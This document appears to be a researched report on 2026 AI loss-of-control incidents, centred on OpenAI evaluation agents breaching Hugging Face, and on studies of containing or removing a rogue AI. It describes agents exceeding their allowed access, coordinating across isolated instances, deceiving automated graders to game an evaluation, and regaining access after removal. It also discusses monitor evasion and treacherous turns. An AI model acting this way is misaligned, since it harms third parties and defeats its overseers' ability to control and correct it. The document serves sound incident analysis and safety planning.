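OpenAI's monitoring therefore raised alerts several times before the attack. The people who saw the alerts did not understand how serious they were, and the leaders responsible for incidents did not know what the messages between agents meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepted that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Wiener had feared that people would not learn what a machine was doing until too late, but people at OpenAI had much of the information and still allowed the evaluation to continue.

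The agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers less than 13 hours after running their first command on one of its machines. Hugging Face cut them off on July 13 and announced the intrusion on July 16. It did not know whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the attack to its models on July 20, nine days after it began, while investigating a separate alert about its own systems.

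METR reported on August 26, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Karnofsky assumed that AI systems would cooperate when he argued that they could win by numbers, and these agents cooperated without anyone asking them to. But they had similar training and tasks, so the episode is weaker evidence about whether agents from rival developers would cooperate.

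OpenAI and METR disagreed about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI concluded that they were trying to cheat by finding solutions to the evaluation. Across many attempts, no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

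On either account, the agents harmed a company whose only relevance to their goal was that it held something useful. This required no hostility and is close to the neglect that Wiener and Bostrom described. It is weaker evidence that the agents gave people no weight at all. OpenAI found that the instructions and tools it uses in its products could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But developers often test their most capable models before adding those protections, and the research model behind this attack was never meant for release.

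### What it took to stop and repair

OpenAI needed several steps to end the incident. On July 20 it stopped the evaluation and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. By July 23 it reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main research model and others derived from it. Staff then found one more saved version, which they shut down on July 29.

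Some effects lasted longer than the agents that caused them. On July 19, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access. In one of the June incidents that Financiarul describes, a model kept its access to an organisation's system after someone had undone its changes. Neither incident required an agent to plan for its own survival. People who switch off an agent may still have to find and remove everything it has left in other systems.

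Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and found no sign that the agents had altered any public models or data sets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. When it first tried to investigate with commercial AI models, their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware.

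The agents had downloaded four private code repositories, and nobody can undo that disclosure. People regained control even though part of the damage was permanent, as in Wiener's story of the bottle factory. They could do so partly because the models had stayed where OpenAI could reach them. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident monitor, noted that no agents left OpenAI's network. Stopping an AI that had copied itself widely would require quite different emergency options.

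### The pauses and the shelved release

The incidents led OpenAI to halt work several more times. In August it paused some reinforcement learning (training that rewards results) on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported on August 18 in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic also stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

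*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reported that the training incident of September 20 led OpenAI to stop the affected run, then announce that it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents' visits to American government websites over the summer. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

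On September 28, OpenAI delayed the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after company researchers raised safety concerns. The Associated Press reported that the company was weighing the model's greater ability to complete tasks against its unauthorised behaviour.

These decisions count against the prediction that competition would make any pause impossible. A leading company repeatedly gave up time on its most valuable projects while rivals worked on theirs. But the pauses were short or partial, and the company losing time also decided when the work could restart. By October 3, OpenAI's agents were again doing internal coding with recent models, so the September pause had either ended for that work or never covered it.

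### Whether the same would happen with a more capable system

The incidents help quantify Wiener's worry that a machine might outpace its operators. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting serious misbehaviour, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. The agents took up to 13 hours to advance through Hugging Face's systems, which would leave ample time for a pause. A system 20 times as fast would take up to 39 minutes, less than the hour OpenAI allows.

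The target also applies only after a monitor has spotted something. OpenAI believes that its new monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. That monitoring relies partly on the reasoning that models write down as they work. In this incident, the models' written reasoning was "highly explicit" about their attempts to deceive automated graders, though OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. The same monitoring would work on a superintelligence only if the system kept revealing its plans in a form people could read, even after learning that people were reading them.

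The successful recoveries are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. Suppose that OpenAI lost control 80 times and recovered every time. If each incident had a 3.7 per cent chance of becoming irreversible, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of 80 recoveries in a row. The record therefore does not rule out a risk of that size, and at that rate another 80 incidents would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one irreversible loss of control. Assuming that future incidents will resemble past ones is optimistic, because a system that could survive a shutdown attempt would differ from the systems that could not.

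People could regain control of a far more capable system in the same way only if they could still reach and turn off the hardware it ran on. The system would also have to leave its operators' communications and accounts intact, and do no damage that prevented them from acting. A corrigible superintelligence, meaning one that accepts correction and shutdown, would meet these conditions willingly. But good behaviour during earlier shutdowns could not rule out a treacherous turn, in which a system cooperates while it is weak and turns against its operators once it is strong enough to succeed.

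The late discoveries also may not predict how long people would take to notice a dangerous superintelligence. Many occurred in testing systems that companies did not watch closely, and OpenAI has improved those systems since July. If monitoring improves faster than the ability of AI systems to avoid it, people could notice a dangerous superintelligence sooner than they noticed the Medicare intrusion. But in most of the incidents, people took weeks or months to find agents that were not trying very hard to hide. A system that understood its monitors and had a reason to avoid them would be harder to catch, and developers would have to improve monitoring enough to catch it before they built it.

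## Plans for regaining control of an AI that has spread, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI could end the attack on Hugging Face because its agents were still running on machines that its staff could reach. Since 2025, a handful of studies have examined what people could do about an AI that had moved beyond its developer's machines. Most come from RAND, an American research organisation, and the same few people wrote or reviewed several of them.

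*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) starts from the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, under which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". People need a plan for regaining control if doing so is extremely costly, but if it is impossible, they can only act beforehand.

Which of these applies depends largely on what the AI needs in order to keep running. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power, and thinks an AI would need all five to operate on a global scale. That suggests three cases:

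- **Known hardware.** The AI runs on machines that people can identify and switch off.
- **Spread but dependent.** It has copied itself widely, but people still generate its electricity, repair its machines and make its chips.
- **Self-sufficient.** It has its own industry and can do all of this without people.

### An AI on known hardware

Shutting down an AI confined to data centres is fairly straightforward technically, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). Operators can stop the program or cut the power to the building. Deciding to do so in time is harder. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that developers and governments had no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. They warned that containment may fail if the AI gains control of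 significant resources before anyone detects the problem.

One recommendation is that developers write procedures for raising the alarm, rehearse them and prepare containment measures that work quickly. Another is that governments consider making developers report incidents. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes eight criteria, applied in sequence, for deciding when other countries need to be involved. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

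Stix and colleagues propose limiting what an AI can reach before anything goes wrong. They ask developers and governments to examine where people use the system, what its surroundings allow it to affect, and what it has permission to do. For example, an AI that schedules repairs at a power station may need to read the sensors but doesn't need to operate the switches. These limits don't depend on knowing the system's goals, so they are useful now. They are weaker against an AI that can break through them or, as Stix and colleagues note, persuade a poorly informed user to remove them.

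Stix and colleagues expect economic and military pressure to erode such limits until society reaches a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something triggers it. Solving alignment would not end this state, because an aligned system can still malfunction. People would have to prevent disaster indefinitely, and even a small yearly chance of failure would add up.

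### Three ways to fight an AI that has spread

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers an AI that has spread around the world and threatens the survival of governments or large numbers of people. He looks for measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States could take alone at short notice. He examines three: electromagnetic pulses, a shutdown of the Internet, and other AI programs.

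Nuclear warheads detonated in space would produce electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimated that each detonation would produce a strong field over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 detonations. Even then, much of the equipment might survive. A building with metal walls and no windows cuts the field to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may be especially well shielded. Nobody could know how much equipment would fail until someone set off a real pulse.

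The power grid is probably more vulnerable to the attack than the computers are, and an AI needs electricity. But without the grid, people would lose water, refrigeration and medical equipment. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concluded that the attack would make sense only if it reduced the AI's ability to threaten people more than it reduced people's ability to fight back.

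An Internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from copying itself further and to prevent its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considered several ways of doing this:

| Approach | Main obstacle | How the AI might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| The largest network operators stop directing traffic | Many of them are outside the United States, and nearly all would have to act together | It sets up routes through smaller and private networks |
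| The organisations that run the Internet's central address directory switch it off | Local copies of the directory would keep most lookups working for about a day | It uses numerical addresses, which machines can read without a directory |
| People physically disconnect cables and exchange points | There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 submarine cables | It uses satellites and private links |

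The Internet's directory of names looks like the easiest target, since 9 of the 12 organisations that run it have their headquarters in the United States. But the directory exists mainly because people remember names more easily than numbers, so losing it might inconvenience them more than the AI. A shutdown would also disrupt payments, emergency services and the control of power and water systems. Every existing copy of the AI would remain in place, and people would have to organise the removal of those copies without the Internet.

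Vermeer's remaining option is to send AI programs after the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, while a "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete its copies. These would do less damage to infrastructure than the other options. However, a tightly controlled hunter may lose to an opponent without such limits, and giving it enough freedom to win might turn it into a second rogue. The hunter's best advantage is that people could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to scavenge computing power from scattered devices.

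Vermeer thought the AI programs were the most likely of the three to work, but called them highly speculative. Overall, he concluded that existing tools were unlikely to be reliable against an AI that had spread worldwide. That finding is limited because he left out anything that needed long negotiation with other countries or that worked only locally. He wrote that if people know the AI's location, cutting power to a data centre or region would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse. He also thought that countries that had planned together would have more options.

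### Removing the last copies

Most of these measures would contain an AI without destroying it. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper, argues that people must remove the AI before they relax the containment, or they will face the same problem again. A contained AI might have hidden parts of itself on many household devices, along with a small program that restarts it when the news reports that the emergency is over. The restarted AI would know how its first attempt had failed.

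Suppose that ten million copies exist, and that each day their number grows by 5 per cent before a clean-up program deletes 8 per cent of them. The number halves about every 20 days, but reaching a single copy takes more than 15 months. If people stop there, that copy can grow back to ten million in about 11 months. If they could stop the copying and keep deleting at the same rate, they would reach the last copy in a little over six months. An Internet shutdown could therefore help a great deal even though it deletes no copies, provided that the clean-up could continue without the Internet.

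Gruetzemacher mentions one nearly certain remedy, leaving the networks off and replacing the computers. He doubts that people would choose this unless the damage was already close to existential. Still, the remedy suggests that people could regain control from an AI that still depended on them, if they were willing to give up that infrastructure for long enough.

Whether leaders would order a response depends on how much they would have to give up. Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes, from measures inside a single facility, through restrictions on networks and computing, to an emergency shutdown of power and production. An emergency shutdown could threaten food, water and medical care for billions of people. Suppose it would kill 10 per cent of humanity but would certainly stop an AI that might otherwise kill everyone. A leader trying to minimise deaths should order it only if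 the chance that the AI would kill everyone is above 10 per cent. If the shutdown had only a 50 per cent chance of working, that threshold would rise to about 18 per cent.

Backup power and stocks of food and medicine would lower that threshold. If they reduced the deaths from a shutdown to 1 per cent of humanity, a leader could justify a shutdown that was certain to work once the probability of catastrophe reached 1 per cent. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends preparing society to survive its own emergency measures, as well as protecting it from the AI.

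Gruetzemacher prefers automatic circuit breakers for accidents without an adversary, like those that halt a falling stock market or shut down a nuclear reactor. These suit a fast chain reaction between AI systems, because separating the systems ends it. They are much less useful against gradual disempowerment, which he also counts as accidental, because no sudden event would trip the breaker.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

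Even good tools would be useless if leaders didn't know what they were facing. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025 with different participants, who played senior members of the United States National Security Council. At the start of the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There were reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible.

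Participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed:

- If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan.
- If terrorists had attacked, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China.
- If an AI was acting on its own, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks.

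They could not mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time. If they wrongly blamed China, they might therefore have lost the partner they needed most. Fear of further attacks also made them favour more aggressive action. They found some steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications.

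A week later in the scenario, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which were spreading through the world's computer systems and taking over factories. The agents had not communicated with anyone, and their motives were unknown. Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively by then. They identified several things that the government lacked:

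- a way to trace an AI attack quickly and analyse the system behind it, since most of the expertise was in private companies
- a list of vulnerable infrastructure, and a way to shut down selected machines without shutting down everything
- a means of counterattacking the AI
- backup systems for services such as food, finance and health care
- a channel to China for this kind of emergency, and a detailed plan made in advance

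In one run, participants pointed out that they would also need communications the AI had not compromised, because nearly all their other plans depended on talking to companies and allies. In two runs, participants discussed what to tell the public. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that this would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

The exercise is better evidence about decision-making than about what an AI could do. Of the 50 participants, 33 took part as analysts and 17 as current or former government principals and staff. The designers decided how far the agents had spread, so the participants' pessimism partly reflects the scenario they were given. But their concern about identifying the attacker was realistic. Hugging Face also did not know at first whose agents had attacked it, although no government had to decide whether to treat that intrusion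 as an act of war.

### An AI with its own industry

Vermeer assumed that his rogue AI could "survive and function without human maintainers", which is a much stronger assumption than that it has spread around the world. An AI needs access to computers to copy itself, but to do without people it would also need control of power stations, chip factories, mines and machines that can repair other machines.

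While an AI depends on human industry, people may be able to weaken it by no longer maintaining its hardware. If a tenth of its computers fail each year and nobody replaces them, it will lose half of them in less than seven years. Stopping maintenance is difficult, however, if people cannot tell which computers the AI is using or need the same ones themselves. The AI might also pay people to help it or deceive them into helping. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests publicity campaigns urging people not to cooperate with rogue AIs.

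A self-sufficient AI would reverse the advantage. It could replace what people destroyed, while people would struggle to replace what they lost. The options compare as follows:

| Measure | Known hardware | Spread but dependent | Self-sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off its computers | Works if people notice in time | Misses unknown copies | Fails unless people can reach its sites by force |
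| Shut down the Internet | Usually unnecessary | Slows it but leaves its copies in place | Has little effect if it has its own network |
| Cut the power | Works locally | May stop it, at enormous cost to people | Fails if it generates its own |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Unnecessary | Uncertain, and devastating for people | May weaken people more than the AI |
| Send AI programs after it | Usually unnecessary | Might work if people can control them | Would have to defeat it on its own machines |

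Whether an AI can spread from known hardware to many other computers depends on its skill at hacking or persuasion, and on whether enough poorly guarded computers could run it. Becoming self-sufficient depends on robotics and manufacturing. With present methods, the necessary construction would take years and be hard to hide, so people would have time to attack it. In Yudkowsky's scenario, microscopic machines remove that delay. If such machines are possible and a superintelligence could design them quickly, there would be very little time between its escape and the point where none of these measures works.

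### Whether infrastructure can be hardened

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, RAND researchers argue that reliable, though not perfect, safeguards are feasible because even the most capable AI must obey fundamental scientific and engineering limits. They dispute the idea that a superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent. Gruetzemacher builds on this approach, suggesting, for instance, that robots should accept commands only with a cryptographic key checked by their hardware, and that people should be able to shut down energy systems by hand.

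According to Gruetzemacher, a RAND framework by Vermeer and Heitzenrater tries to leave a superintelligence with only routes that carry a significant risk of failing or being noticed, such as stealing a cryptographic key, exploiting a hardware fault or persuading someone who has the key to use it. Guessing the key would be impractical however intelligent the machine was. A 256-bit key has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values, and a machine that tried 10<sup>30</sup> of them every second for ten billion years would still have almost no chance of finding the right one.

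Suppose each attempt by the AI to persuade an employee has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding and a 10 per cent chance of being reported. At a single site, the AI has about a 9 per cent chance of succeeding before somebody reports it. If it can try 100 sites separately and needs to succeed at only one, it is almost certain to do so. But if the first report alerts every site and ends the attempts, its chance stays at 9 per cent. Hardening therefore depends as much on a fast, shared response as on each site's own security, and participants in the Robot Insurgency exercise thought the United States lacked such a response.

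*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* replies to the RAND researchers. It contrasts their approach, which would stop a superintelligence where it tries to do harm, with older proposals to confine it where it was built. If the researchers' approach worked, it would also protect people from a company or government that used an obedient superintelligence to seize power, which alignment alone would not do. However, it would have to work against every dangerous system, including those whose developers never agreed to any restrictions.

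Gruetzemacher hopes that strong defences would also deter an AI by making a takeover less certain. This could restrain an agent that expects to do well under human control, but it would do much less to restrain the paperclip maximiser that gains by trying even at odds of one in a million. Gruetzemacher notes that a system that expects people to replace it soon may take large risks. A failed attempt could help people if the system still depended on them, because they would learn of the danger in time to act.
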